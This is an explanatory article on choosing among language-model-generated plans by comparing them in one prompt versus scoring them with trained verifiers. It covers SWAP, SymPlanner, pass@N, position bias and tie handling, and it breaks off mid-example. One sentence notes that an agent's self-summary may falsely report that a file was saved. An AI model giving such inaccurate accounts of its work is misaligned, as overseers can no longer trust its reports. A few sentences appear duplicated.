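# Choosing among candidate plans by comparing them in a prompt, and how this differs from using a trained verifier

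## What it means to choose a plan by comparison

A large language model generates text, which can be a plan, such as the moves of a robot arm, the edits that repair a piece of software, or the steps of a calculation. Because the model chooses its words partly at random, two requests for the same task usually produce different plans, and one may work where the other fails. Many systems therefore request several plans and keep one. Choosing by comparison means placing two or more plans in a single prompt and asking a language model which is best. The usual alternative is a trained verifier, a separate model that scores one plan at a time.

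A candidate is one of the competing plans. It can be a finished plan, the opening part of one, or a run that an agent has already completed. The selector is whatever picks the winner, and contrastive selection means asking a model to pick among candidates shown together. Whether to compare candidates is a separate choice from whether to train the model. Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning*, call the method Contrastive Ranking and use it in a planning system named SWAP. They fine-tuned the model that does the comparing, adjusting its weights on labelled examples. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SymPlanner*, put a similar question to off-the-shelf GPT models and describe no fine-tuning.

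### Why a pool of plans needs a selector

Take a robot hand that moves one block at a time. Block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A language model writes four plans:

- **Direct:** put C on the table, stack B on C, stack A on B.
- **Illegal:** stack B on C at once, then pick up A. The hand cannot pick up A, because C is still on top of it.
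- **Unfinished:** put C on the table, stack A on B, stop. Every move is legal, but B never gets onto C.
- **Roundabout:** put C on the table, stack A on B, take A off again, then build the tower properly. This works, with four wasted actions.

All four look reasonable on a quick reading, and nothing in the text marks the two that work.

Now suppose the model writes four plans for each of ten tasks. All four plans are right on three tasks, and three are right on two tasks. Two are right on the blocks task. Two other tasks have one right plan each, and the last two have none. In total, 22 of the 40 plans are right, so a plan picked at random succeeds 55% of the time, which is the pass@1 rate. Eight of the ten tasks have at least one right plan, so a perfect selector would succeed on 80% of tasks, which is the oracle pass@N rate for N = 4. No selector can do better, because it can only choose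 among the plans the model wrote.

A real selector usually lands somewhere between. If it ends up with a right plan on seven tasks, its recovered gap is

(success with the selector − pass@1) / (oracle pass@N − pass@1) = (70 − 55) / (80 − 55) = 60%.

The choice of plan affects the result on only five of the ten tasks, because every plan is right on three and none is right on two. On the other five, random choice would succeed 2.5 times on average, and this selector succeeded four times. The recovered gap can also be negative. If a selector picks wrong plans because they sound confident and succeeds on only five of the ten tasks, it does worse than random choice and its recovered gap is −20%.

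In practice, the gap between picking a run at random and always picking a correct one when it exists is large enough to be worth trying to close. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, ran an agent built on GPT-5.5 five times on each task of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of long command-line jobs. A random run succeeded 83.1% of the time (pass@1), and at least one of the five runs succeeded on 92.1% of tasks (oracle pass@5). Their selector, an unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash that scores two runs in one prompt, reached 86.5%, recovering about 38% of the gap. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it recovered about 25%, scoring 78.2% against 76.1% for random selection and a ceiling of 84.4%. When they pooled runs from across the whole Terminal-Bench leaderboard, the ceiling rose to 98.9%, so the pool contained a correct run for nearly every task and the hard part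 was identifying it.

### Four kinds of selector

An exact checker is a program that tests a candidate against fixed rules. For the blocks, it would simulate every move, reject the illegal and unfinished plans, and pass the other two. If such a program exists and covers everything that matters, there is little reason to ask a language model to do the same check. SymPlanner has a checker, a symbolic environment that carries out each proposed action and reports whether it was valid. It still needs a second selector because many of its choices involve unfinished plans, and a legal first move may not help reach the goal. For most tasks outside puzzles, code and formal mathematics, nobody has written an exact checker.

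A majority vote takes the answer that most candidates reach. It needs no judge, but it works only if enough candidates agree. *RankPrompt* (Hu, Ge and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which they all differ. Bob has $27,000 to spend on books for three schools, 100 books cost $500, and the question is how many books each school gets. One answer treats $500 as the price of a single book and gets 18. Another calculates the total correctly but forgets to divide it among the schools, and gets 5,400. The third does both steps correctly and gets 1,800. Each answer has one vote, so the vote can't choose between them. Voting is even harder with plans, because two good plans rarely consist of the same words. One could compare the end states of the block plans instead, and the two correct ones would then agree, but for a software repair it is much less clear what to count.

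Pointwise scoring judges each candidate alone, with a number or a yes or no, and takes the highest. The score can come from a prompt ("rate this solution from 1 to 10") or from a scoring model trained on labelled examples. An outcome reward model learns from finished solutions, each labelled by checking its final answer against the known one, and gives a new solution a single confidence score. A process reward model scores every intermediate step, so its training data needs a label for each step. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) lists three sources for those labels: human annotators, language models acting as judges, and rollouts. To label a step with rollouts, a model continues from it many times, and the share of continuations that end correctly becomes the label. If six of eight succeed, the step gets 0.75. A score learned this way estimates the chance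 that continuing from that step will lead to a correct answer.

Some reward models instead learn from preference pairs, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. The model learns to give the better answer the higher score. Skywork-Reward-V2, for example, was trained on 26 million preference pairs, according to *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026). Although it learned from comparisons, it scores each answer separately when used, so it belongs with pointwise scoring.

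In the remaining kind, contrastive selection, the model sees several candidates in one prompt and compares them. The number of candidates in the prompt is the group size. Hu and colleagues show all five of theirs at once, while others show two at a time and combine the verdicts. With some prompts the model picks a winner, and with others, like the one Kwok and colleagues use, it scores each candidate while seeing both. Unlike pointwise scoring, contrastive selection can suffer from position bias, where the model favours a candidate because of its place in the prompt.

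### The argument from calibration

The SWAP paper by Xiong and colleagues makes two criticisms of process reward models that suggest why reading two plans together could work better than reading them one after the other. First, such a model reduces each candidate to one number, which hides the differences between them. The direct and roundabout block plans might both score 0.9, even though the roundabout plan wastes four actions. Second, raw scores may not be comparable across candidates without calibration and further context.

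A scorer is well calibrated if, among all the candidates to which it gives 0.9, about 90% are right. Many scorers are poorly calibrated. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* turned Skywork's raw scores into probabilities in the standard way and found an average prediction of 0.90 where the true rate was 0.47. One reason is that preference training typically uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that answer *i* beats answer *j* is 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)), where r is the score. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding five to every score would fit the training data equally well, and nothing ties a given score to a particular chance of being right. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about prompted scoring. A model that grades solutions in isolation has nothing to compare them with, and it often gives high marks to wrong solutions that look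 plausible. They call this calibration collapse.

Although their paper is about how badly calibrated process reward models are, Park and colleagues point out that picking the best candidate requires only the right order. Suppose two plans have true chances of success of 0.6 and 0.3, and an over-optimistic scorer gives them 0.95 and 0.80. Both scores are far too high, but the better plan still wins. Calibration matters for other decisions, such as when to stop sampling or when to give up.

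This reply takes a good deal out of the argument, I think fairly, but not all of it.

This reply answers much of the argument, but not all of it. Miscalibration does harm when the error varies between candidates in the same pool, as when a scorer gives long plans higher scores whether or not they work. SWAP is exposed to this problem because its pool at any step can include actions that extend different partial plans, and a scorer that overrates one branch would change the ranking.

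The complaint about single numbers also needs narrowing. A bare verdict of "the first plan" carries even less information than a score, so any advantage of comparison must arise before the verdict. SWAP's comparing model writes out the differences between the candidates before it chooses. A pointwise judge can also write a critique before it gives a number, but it sees only one candidate. The answer of 5,400 books seems plausible until the judge also sees one that divides by three. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, liken this to an eye test, where the optometrist asks patients whether lens one or lens two is better and never asks for their prescription.

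People may well judge this way, but it is only a hypothesis that language models do, and the early evidence for it was weak. Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose among five answers on eight reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy was 78.8% when the model scored each answer alone, 78.9% with majority voting, and 79.4% with a plain comparison prompt; the highest possible was 88.3%. The plain comparison prompt did worse than scoring on three of the eight benchmarks. Adding a worked example of a good comparison raised the average to 81.1%, so most of the improvement over scoring came with the example. Singh and colleagues ran a more controlled test, in which the model rated solutions on the same 1–10 scale whether it read them alone or in pairs. They report gains of up to 10% for pairs on code and mathematics.

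### From plan verifiers to prompted comparison

The method grew out of work on trained verifiers. In *Learning and Leveraging Verifiers to Improve Planning Capabilities of Pre-trained Language Models* (May 2023), Arora and Kambhampati fine-tuned GPT-2, a small early language model, to write plans for arranging blocks, and found that it often proposed illegal moves. They then trained a verifier to judge whether a move was valid in a given state. They took valid examples from existing plans and made invalid ones by pairing states with random moves, accepting that a few of these would be legal. With up to 25 attempts per problem, the verifier raised the share of problems solved from 37.5% to 65.5%. They ended the paper by asking whether prompting alone could produce such a verifier.

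*Tree of Thoughts* (2023), from the same month, already contained part of an answer. Its search procedure can show an unmodified model several partial solutions in one prompt and have it vote for the most promising, which helps with qualities such as the coherence of a passage. RankPrompt, in March 2024, focused on the comparison itself and instructed the model to go through the answers step by step. That October, SWAP extended the idea to planning, comparing whole plans, single actions and predicted results of actions. In May 2025, SymPlanner replaced SWAP's predicted results with a symbolic environment and used a prompted model for the comparisons instead of a fine-tuned one.

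### Two choices, four combinations

| | Judges each candidate alone | Compares candidates in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **No training for the job** | A prompt asking for a score from 1 to 10 | SymPlanner's prompted GPT models |
| **Training for the job** | Skywork-Reward-V2 | SWAP's fine-tuned comparing model |

SWAP's place in the table is slightly at odds with the case Xiong and colleagues make for it. They object that process reward models need step-by-step labels, which are hard to obtain, but their comparing model also learned from such labels. These were generated automatically, with between 8,200 and 100,200 training pairs per benchmark. They also doubted that prompting one model to both write and judge candidates would be enough for complex reasoning. Singh and colleagues cover both cells of the right-hand column by testing a prompted comparison and also training a single model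 to write solutions and compare them.

A fair test of comparison has to stay within one row of the table, because setting SWAP against a prompted scorer would mix the effect of comparing with the effect of training. Guan and Du stayed within the top row. They gave the same unmodified models the same list of aspects, which are named criteria such as logical soundness, and had them either approve each candidate alone or compare two at a time. Comparing gave better results in all 15 pairings of a generating model with a benchmark. When they dropped the aspects and asked only which solution was better, five times per match, comparing did worse than approving each candidate aspect by aspect in nine of the ten pairings they tested.

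## Preparing the candidates and writing the comparison prompt

SymPlanner builds a plan one move at a time and runs a comparison at every step. Two of its parts are language models: a policy, which proposes moves, and a discriminator, which compares them. The third is the symbolic environment, which keeps track of where each block is. Xiong and colleagues run these steps in a loop:

1. The policy proposes several next moves for each unfinished plan.
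2. A language model translates each proposal into a short command, such as "stack, red, yellow", and the environment tries to carry it out.
3. If the move is illegal, the policy receives a list of the failed attempts and proposes another.
4. The discriminator compares the surviving moves, reading each one next to the state it would lead to, and keeps the best three.
5. Any plan that has reached the goal goes into a pool of finished plans and gives up its place in the search. The others return to the first step.

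The loop ends after 16 steps, or sooner if no places remain. The discriminator then picks one plan from the finished pool.

The correction prompt in step 3 contains the rules of the game, the current state and the illegal actions the policy has already tried, without identifying which rule each action broke. In the worked example, the blue block has to go on the orange one, but a red block sits on the blue and a yellow block sits on the orange. The policy has already tried to unstack blue from red, pick up blue, and put down yellow, all of which were illegal. The right reply is to unstack yellow from orange.

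Correction makes a move legal but not necessarily useful. In another worked example in the same prompt, the goal is to put red on orange, but blue is still on red. The model reply is "Pick up the yellow block", which is legal but does not help reach the goal. The discriminator's job is to catch such moves.

### One comparison, with two legal moves

The first worked example in SymPlanner's comparison prompt has three blocks. Orange sits on blue, blue and red are on the table, and the goal is blue on orange. The prompt lays this out in four parts:

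- the goal;
- the initial state, followed by any moves made so far and the state after each;
- the options: unstack orange from blue (option 1) or pick up red (option 2);
- the futures: after option 1 the hand holds orange and nothing covers blue; after option 2 the hand holds red and orange is still on blue.

The instructions tell the model to reply in two fields. Under "Comparison", it must analyse whether each option obeys the rules, what the option changes, and how far it helps. Under "Conclusion", it writes only "Option 1" or "Option 2", so that a program can read the verdict. In the example comparison, both moves are legal. Option 1 frees the blue block, so that the hand can put orange on the table and then stack blue on it. Option 2 leaves orange and blue as they were, so the conclusion is "Option 1".

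The same appendix has a prompt that rates a plan alone, and its first example also opens by unstacking orange from blue. The model receives the goal, the initial state, the moves and the states they produce, and gives a score from 1 to 10. A 1 means illegal or counterproductive moves, a 5 means legal moves that don't help, and a 10 means legal moves that clearly do. On that scale, picking up red should get about 5 and unstacking orange near 10, so separate ratings would lead to the same choice here. Comparing moves is more useful when both help and would each get an 8.

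The rating prompt also requires the model to give its score "DIRECTLY", while the comparison prompt requires a detailed analysis first. Any difference in results from swapping the prompts would therefore include the effect of written reasoning as well as the effect of comparing plans.

Some of the worked examples contain errors. The fourth comparison offers three moves, two of which are illegal because the hand is not holding the block it is supposed to stack. The environment should have removed both before the comparison. The future listed for one of them omits the red block. The translation prompt turns "pick up the orange block" into a command about the blue block. A capable model may well work despite these mistakes, but the simulator could have produced all of these states correctly, so it seems sensible to use it to generate the examples too.

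### SWAP's formula and its list of pitfalls

SWAP works on mathematics, logic and code, where there is no blocks program to run, so a fine-tuned language model predicts the result of each action. Xiong and colleagues write the comparison of actions as a formula. With slightly simpler symbols, it is

(E, a*) ~ P(E, a* | M, G, H, s, {(a₁, s′₁), …, (a_K, s′_K)}).

The discriminator receives the goal G, the overall plan H, the current state s, a list M of known pitfalls and a group of K options. Each option pairs an action (a₁ to a_K) with its predicted next state s′. The discriminator then generates an explanation E of how the options differ and a best action a*. Each state also includes a graph that records which statements follow from which.

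Language models write from left to right, so the formula splits into two steps. If x stands for everything after the bar, then

P(E, a* | x) = P(E | x) × P(a* | E, x).

The explanation comes first and the choice depends on it.

SWAP uses the formula in two other forms. To compare whole plans, it replaces the actions with plans and the next states with the plans' final states. To compare several predictions of what one action will do, it keeps the current state and the action but drops the goal and the plan, which don't affect whether a prediction is accurate.

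The pitfall list comes from training questions. For each one, GPT-4o writes general advice for checking an answer, without giving a solution plan. For a question on multiplying polynomials, the advice includes watching the signs and combining terms of the same degree. When a new question arrives, SWAP turns it into a vector of numbers (an embedding), finds the five training questions whose vectors point in the most similar directions, and puts their advice into the prompt. In tests, compressing the advice was faster but slightly less accurate.

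Removing the list lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 1.6 points on each of the six benchmarks, so the list gives a small but consistent gain. That gain depends on having a stock of similar questions. For an unusual planning task, a short handwritten list of common mistakes would be the obvious substitute, but SWAP's experiments didn't include one.

### Filter first, then make sure the candidates differ

If an exact checker exists, it should run before the comparison. With the four block plans, the language model would then only have to choose between the direct one and the roundabout one. This saves comparisons and prevents a well-written illegal plan from winning.

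SWAP's filter is weaker than a simulator. It checks that the graph of statements has the right format, that each statement's dependencies make sense, that the reasoning isn't circular, and that nothing is redundant or disconnected. A false statement in the right format would pass, so the discriminator still has to check for errors.

A checker's result can also determine which question goes in the prompt. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a method for training coding agents that groups their runs by whether they passed an exact test, then compares runs only within each group. The model judges which failed run made better progress or which successful run behaved more cleanly, so it never has to judge what the test has already settled. The prompt also includes a known correct fix, called a reference patch, which a system choosing a plan for a new bug wouldn't have.

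Filtering is of little use if the survivors are three wordings of the same plan. SWAP deals with this while it is generating candidates. It takes the model's probabilities for the next word, subtracts the probabilities of words that would merely paraphrase an earlier candidate, sets negative results to zero and rescales the rest:

P_new = Norm(P_original − γ × P_paraphrase).

In the paper's example, the model would start a step with "Let" with probability 0.6, "Simplify" with 0.2 and "Consider" with 0.2. An earlier candidate was "Let x be 4", and its paraphrase probabilities are 0.5 for "Let", 0.3 for "Consider" and 0.2 for "Set". With γ = 1, subtracting these leaves 0.1 for "Let", 0.2 for "Simplify" and less than zero for the others. After rescaling, "Simplify" has a two-in-three chance, so the new candidate will probably take a different approach. In the experiments, γ starts at 0.7 and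 shrinks by 5% with each token (a word or piece of a word). It is about 0.25 by the twentieth token, so the subtraction mainly affects how a candidate begins.

This takes extra training, since the model has to learn what counts as a paraphrase. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the choice of words more random, is much easier. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, raised it from 0.6 to 1.0 for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competition mathematics. The success rate of single solutions hardly changed (65.8% to 65.7%), but the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the pool rose from 81.0% to 81.7%. The same model then read the pool and wrote a final answer, and the accuracy of those answers rose from 74.1% to 75.2%.

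In that experiment the model could write a new answer, perhaps combining the good parts of several candidates, instead of choosing an existing one. When Aggarwal and colleagues repeated the process over several rounds, accuracy never rose above the share of problems that had a right solution in the first pool. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) cites earlier findings that such merged answers often copy one of the inputs, and trains its models only to select. Another reason to select among plans is that the chosen plan has already been through the checker, whereas a merged plan would need a new check.

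### How far ahead to simulate

A comparison prompt can show the state right after the next action, the state at the end of the whole plan, or something in between. In SWAP's experiments, the final state worked best for comparing whole plans. For comparing single actions, the next state was enough, and including later states lowered accuracy. SWAP's error analysis found that later actions had introduced mistakes, which distorted the judgment of the first action.

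If each simulated step has a 95% chance of being right, and errors are independent, all ten steps of a plan will be right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A later blunder can therefore make a good first move look worse than a mediocre one that happened to be followed by better steps.

Whole plans are different because the selector has to judge the later steps too. In one of SWAP's worked examples, the task is to find k so that 2x² + kx + 3 = 0 has whole-number solutions. The two candidate plans both say that k² − 24 must be a perfect square and then say to solve for k, so their text alone gives almost no basis for choosing between them. They differ only when the model carries them out. The first ends with k = 4 or −4, for which k² − 24 is negative, and the second ends with k = 7.

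The SymPlanner paper is inconsistent about how far to simulate each move. Its algorithm continues to the step limit, but every worked example in its comparison prompt stops at the next state. SWAP's results favour stopping there. An exact simulator makes no errors about what a move does, but simulating further still requires choosing later moves, and those choices can be bad.

A language model can stand in for the environment when no exact simulator exists and real trials would be harmful. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) has an agent carry out several complete runs against predicted observations, so no messages are sent or files deleted. The simulator scores each predicted outcome separately, and the highest-scoring run is chosen. With GPT-5.4 on the AppWorld benchmark, success in the real environment rose from 52.3% with one simulated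 run to 65.3% with sixteen. Without a Python tool in the simulation, the figures were 45.1% and 60.2%. Because the candidates are complete runs, simulating to the end fits SWAP's finding. The lower success without the Python tool suggests that the quality of the simulation matters a good deal.

### Reasons before the verdict

Both SWAP and SymPlanner make the model write its comparison before it chooses. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how much reasoning before the verdict improves accuracy. They gave small Qwen3 models pairs of responses from RewardBench, where the better response is known, and ran each model with and without this reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points and took 1.82 times the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead added 4.5 points and took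 more than eight times the computation.

Reasoning did not help everywhere. On safety questions, the same model scored 95.3% with a written list of criteria and 87.7% with reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below 50% on the difficult chat questions even when it reasoned, which is worse than random guessing. If a model can't tell two candidates apart, asking it to reason will only produce reasons for a bad choice.

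The order of the fields in the reply is easy to get wrong. *ReasoningBank* (2025) has a prompt that shows a model all of an agent's runs and asks for a structured reply with the index of the best run first and a detailed analysis second. A model that fills in the fields in that order chooses before it writes any analysis, so the analysis can justify the choice but not change it. Swapping the two fields avoids this with no extra work.

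*ReGE* (2026) shows the model several runs, asks which one is most likely to be fully correct, and demands the run's name "and nothing else", without reasons. If the reply contains no usable name, the system tries again, up to eight attempts in total, and then uses the first run in the list. Omitting the reasons may do little harm if the model reasons privately before it answers, but it leaves no explanation to read when a choice turns out to be wrong.

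### Whether to allow "no preference"

SymPlanner requires the model to choose exactly one option. *Reasoning Arena* (2026), which compares mathematical solutions to produce training signals, also allows "Tie". *Before the Action* (2026), which ranks models by the hypotheses they propose, allows five verdicts. The first candidate scores 1 if it is much better, 0.75 if somewhat better, 0.5 for a tie, 0.25 if somewhat worse and 0 if much worse.

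Forcing the model to pick a winner between two equally good plans does no harm in a single choice, because either plan will do. It becomes a problem when a system adds up many verdicts, because each forced choice between equals awards a full win based on noise or on which plan came first in the prompt. A tie also lets the system apply a sensible rule, such as preferring the shorter plan. But the model may call a tie whenever a comparison is difficult, and difficult comparisons are where a selector is most useful. A five-level scale is a reasonable compromise, since the model can favor one plan slightly without giving it a clear win.

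None of these formats covers the case where every candidate is wrong. This happens in SWAP's quadratic equation example, where the worked comparison selects the plan that ends with k = 7 and labels it correct. But 2x² + 7x + 3 = 0 has the solutions −3 and −½, and −½ is not a whole number. No value of k gives two whole-number solutions, because the solutions always multiply to 3/2. Both plans had failed, but the prompt only called for a choice of the better one. The example's pitfall list includes advice to substitute the solutions back into the equation, which would have exposed the problem. A prompt can include "none of these" as an option, or a separate check can pass or fail the winner on its own.

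### Two, three or the whole pool

Pairs are the simplest group size, and SWAP used them in both training and inference. SymPlanner lists a group size of three in its settings but also states that each option is compared with one alternative, which means pairs. Three of its four worked examples have two options, and the other has three.

The most direct test of larger groups is in *GenSelect* (Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues, 2025). The open model QwQ-32B wrote 64 solutions to each of 256 competition mathematics problems, then judged them in a knockout tournament, seeing 2, 4, 8 or 16 solutions at a time. Accuracy was 72.1%, 72.6%, 72.3% and 72.1% respectively, so group size made practically no difference to accuracy, but larger groups needed far fewer comparisons. Judging in pairs takes 63 comparisons over six rounds, while judging sixteen at a time takes five over two rounds, with four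 in the first round and then a final between the four winners.

I would expect plans to be harder than this.

 

Under the GenSelect prompt, the model first groups the solutions by final answer and explains the contradictions. Sixteen solutions may contain only three or four different answers, which leaves the model much less to compare. Sixteen plans for a software repair are harder to group, so the model would have to keep track of all of them.

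Aggarwal and colleagues compared pairs with triplets less directly, by training a small Qwen3 model on open-ended requests. The reward came from an unmodified copy of the same model, which scored responses one at a time, in pairs or in triplets. The table shows how often the trained model's responses beat a fixed set of reference responses on two benchmarks.

| How the judge saw the n responses | Judgments | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing |
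|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | n | 40.1% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Each paired with one fixed response | 2n | 41.0% | 6.3% | 13.9% |
| All pairs | n(n − 1)/2 | 43.9% | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| All triplets | n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 | 42.0% | 10.1% | 13.1% |

Triplets did best only on the hard prompts, where the margins of error for pairs and triplets just overlap. Pairs did best on the other two measures. Eight responses also give 56 triplets but only 28 pairs, so some of the gain on hard prompts may come from having twice as many judgments rather than from seeing three responses together. This is weak evidence for groups of three, and it concerns training rewards rather than choosing a plan.

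Prompt length usually limits how many solutions can be compared at once. QwQ-32B can handle 40,960 tokens, including its own reply, and Toshniwal and colleagues report difficulties with more than 16 solutions at once. An earlier version of the method, in *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025), showed the model subsets of up to 16 solutions and voted over the results. It became unstable with more than 32 solutions, which the paper attributes to the solutions no longer all fitting in one prompt. A knockout avoids part of this problem because every solution is compared at least once.

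Comparing plans in pairs is a sensible default when the differences are subtle or the plans are long. Larger groups make sense when the plans are short and there are many of them. It is easy to test both approaches on a few dozen tasks with known answers.

### Fitting long runs into the prompt

A block plan takes up a few lines, but an agent's run can fill hundreds of pages with commands, outputs and screenshots. Even two such runs may not fit in one prompt, so most systems compare summaries. Toshniwal and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing complete reasoning instead of summaries, but a modest benefit from having another model write new summaries of QwQ's solutions.

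Mathematical solutions are easier to summarise than plans because a summary keeps the final answer, which is usually enough to compare them. In a plan, the decisive detail can be a single step in the middle. For example, "Stacks B on C, then A on B" accurately summarises both the direct and illegal block plans from earlier, but omits whether C was taken off A first, which is the only difference between them. An agent's own summary is riskier still because it will repeat the agent's mistakes, such as reporting that a file was saved when it wasn't.

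*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) addresses the second problem well. For each action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after and describes what changed. These descriptions form a short "behavior narrative" of the run, and a second model is given all the narratives in one prompt and picks the best run. Each narrative is based on what happened on the screen rather than what the agent intended. It still omits anything the first model misses, and the second model can't detect the omission.

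The alternative is not to summarise in advance. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) presents AggAgent, which gives the comparing model tools to look up the passages it needs in the runs. This is meant to let the model reason across runs without "lossy compression" or excessive cost. For the block plans, such a model could check whether C had moved, but it would first have to suspect a problem there. A simple precaution is therefore to put error messages, test results and the final state into the prompt word for word instead of summarising them.

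## Getting a dependable verdict from one comparison

A model's verdict on two plans can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with the plans. The model may favour a plan because of its position in the prompt, or give both plans the same score. Running the same prompt again may reverse the verdict, and a question as broad as "which is better?" may lead the model to reward length or polish. The remedies require no training, but most require extra calls to the model.

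### The order of the candidates

Xiong and colleagues noticed position bias in SWAP's comparing model, which tended to pick the first option when the choices were similar. They shuffled the position of the correct option in the training data so the model couldn't learn to favour one position. They also shuffle the options before each comparison at inference.

Some models favour the first option and others the second, so a program can't simply correct for the bias. The bias can also change with the solutions being compared. In the experiments by Guan and Du, GPT-5-mini chose the first of two GPT-5.2 solutions 32% to 36% of the time, depending on the benchmark, where an unbiased judge would choose it about half the time. When it compared solutions from the much weaker Qwen3-8B, it chose the first 46% to 68% of the time.

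Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, found an even sharper reversal. They had GPT-5.4-mini compare school texts for ease of reading and student essays for quality, showing each pair in both orders. When the verdict changed with the order, the model favoured whichever text came first in 97% of cases for the school texts and 3% for the essays.

The layout of the prompt matters too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge pairs of summaries of 200 science news articles, with the article placed either before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured whichever summary was next to the article. Prompts for comparing plans usually put the task first, so if the same pattern held, the judge would favour the first plan. But when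 Guan and Du put the question first, GPT-5-mini favoured the second GPT-5.2 solution. No rule of thumb looks safe, so it is better to measure the bias for the model, prompt and type of plan in use.

A simple measure of a verdict's dependability is how often it changes when the two candidates swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports this for three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers. The table shows those results alongside others.

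| Judge | Material | Pairs where swapping changed the verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Answers to questions | 76% | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) |
| Qwen3 4B | Answers to questions | 44% | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Answers to questions | 25% | *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* |
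| DeepSeek-V3.1 | News summaries, worse layout | 53% | Zarei and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-120b | News summaries, better layout | 24% | Zarei and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Student essays | 27% | Brocai and Becker |
| GPT-5.4-mini | School texts | 20% | Brocai and Becker |

The rows can't be used to rank the models because the test materials differ. Models can still differ widely on the same material. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on one set of summaries and counted 142 order-dependent results for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 908 for Claude Haiku 4.5. In 794 of those 908, Haiku chose whichever summary came second in both orders.

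The easiest remedy for position bias is to shuffle the order of the plans. Suppose a judge prefers the direct block plan to the roundabout one 95% of the time when the direct plan comes second, but only 55% of the time when it comes first. With a random order, the judge picks the direct plan 75% of the time. Shuffling keeps one plan from getting the favoured position every time, though it doesn't make the judge any better on average. It turns a constant bias into random error, which further comparisons can average out.

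Asking in both orders costs twice as much, but it reveals whether the order mattered. If the two answers in this example are independent, three things can happen:

- Both answers favour the direct plan: 0.95 × 0.55, or about 52% of the time.
- Both favour the roundabout plan: 0.05 × 0.45, or about 2%.
- The answers disagree: about 46%.

When the answers agree, they are right about 96% of the time. The value of the second question therefore depends on how the system handles disagreements. Guan and Du settle each one by a coin toss. In the example, that gives 52% plus half of 46%, or 75%, which is the same accuracy as asking one shuffled question instead of two. This would be true with any numbers, because a coin toss always makes the overall accuracy equal to the average of the two questions' accuracies.

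Treating a disagreement as an abstention would be better than settling it with a coin toss, and it takes no extra computation. In Guan and Du's method, five judges vote on each pair. If all five behaved like the judge above and made independent errors, the vote would pick the right winner about 90% of the time with coin tosses and about 97% with abstentions. Real judges share some of their errors, so the difference would be smaller.

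Brocai and Becker also argue that a changed verdict amounts to a tie. They sorted pairs of school texts by how far apart teachers had rated the two texts. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict after a swap on 66% of pairs in the closest quarter and 96% in the most distant quarter, so a changed verdict often means the candidates are about equally good.

However, plans with similar wording can differ greatly in quality. The direct and illegal block plans differ by one move, and only one of them works. Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs on which judges changed their verdict were barely more similar in wording than the other pairs. All their summaries were close to paraphrases of one another, which limits how much this finding can show. Still, it is a reason not to use textual similarity to decide which pairs to check again.

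Zarei and colleagues also tried to reduce the disagreements by letting the judge answer "Equal" and having it reflect on each criterion separately. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% in all eight combinations of judge and layout. Part of that drop may come from judges answering "Equal" both times, which counts as agreement but doesn't choose a winner.

Agreement between the two orders doesn't make a verdict correct. A judge that always preferred the longer plan would give the same verdict in both orders. A judge can also rank well despite inconsistent verdicts. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, kept its verdict on only 22% of the school-text pairs, yet its ranking matched the teachers' almost as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which kept its verdict on 78%. Brocai and Becker found that consistency on the most distant pairs predicted a judge's accuracy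 much better than overall consistency did. To test a judge for plans, one could therefore use pairs in which one plan clearly works and the other clearly fails, and check whether the verdict is correct and stays the same when the order is swapped.

### Ties between whole-number scores

With many comparison prompts, the model scores each candidate and a program picks the one with the higher score. When the scores are whole numbers, they are often equal. Kwok and colleagues tested such a judge on pairs of agent runs from Terminal-Bench V2, one correct and one incorrect, and it gave both runs the same score in 26.7% of pairs.

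One cause of ties is that models use only a small part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 models score responses one at a time, using pairs in which one response was known to be preferred. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave the preferred response a higher score in 50.1% of pairs and the same score in another 42.5%. On a scale from 1 to 10, ties fell to 27.1%. Widening the scale is therefore an easy first step, though many ties remain.

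Kwok and colleagues use information that an ordinary judge throws away. Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The usual method keeps only the token that the model writes. Their method, LLM-as-a-Verifier, takes the average of all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities:

expected score = p₁ × 1 + p₂ × 2 + … + p_G × G,

where p₁ is the probability of a score of 1, and G is the number of levels on the scale.

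Suppose a model scores two plans from 1 to 5, with these probabilities:

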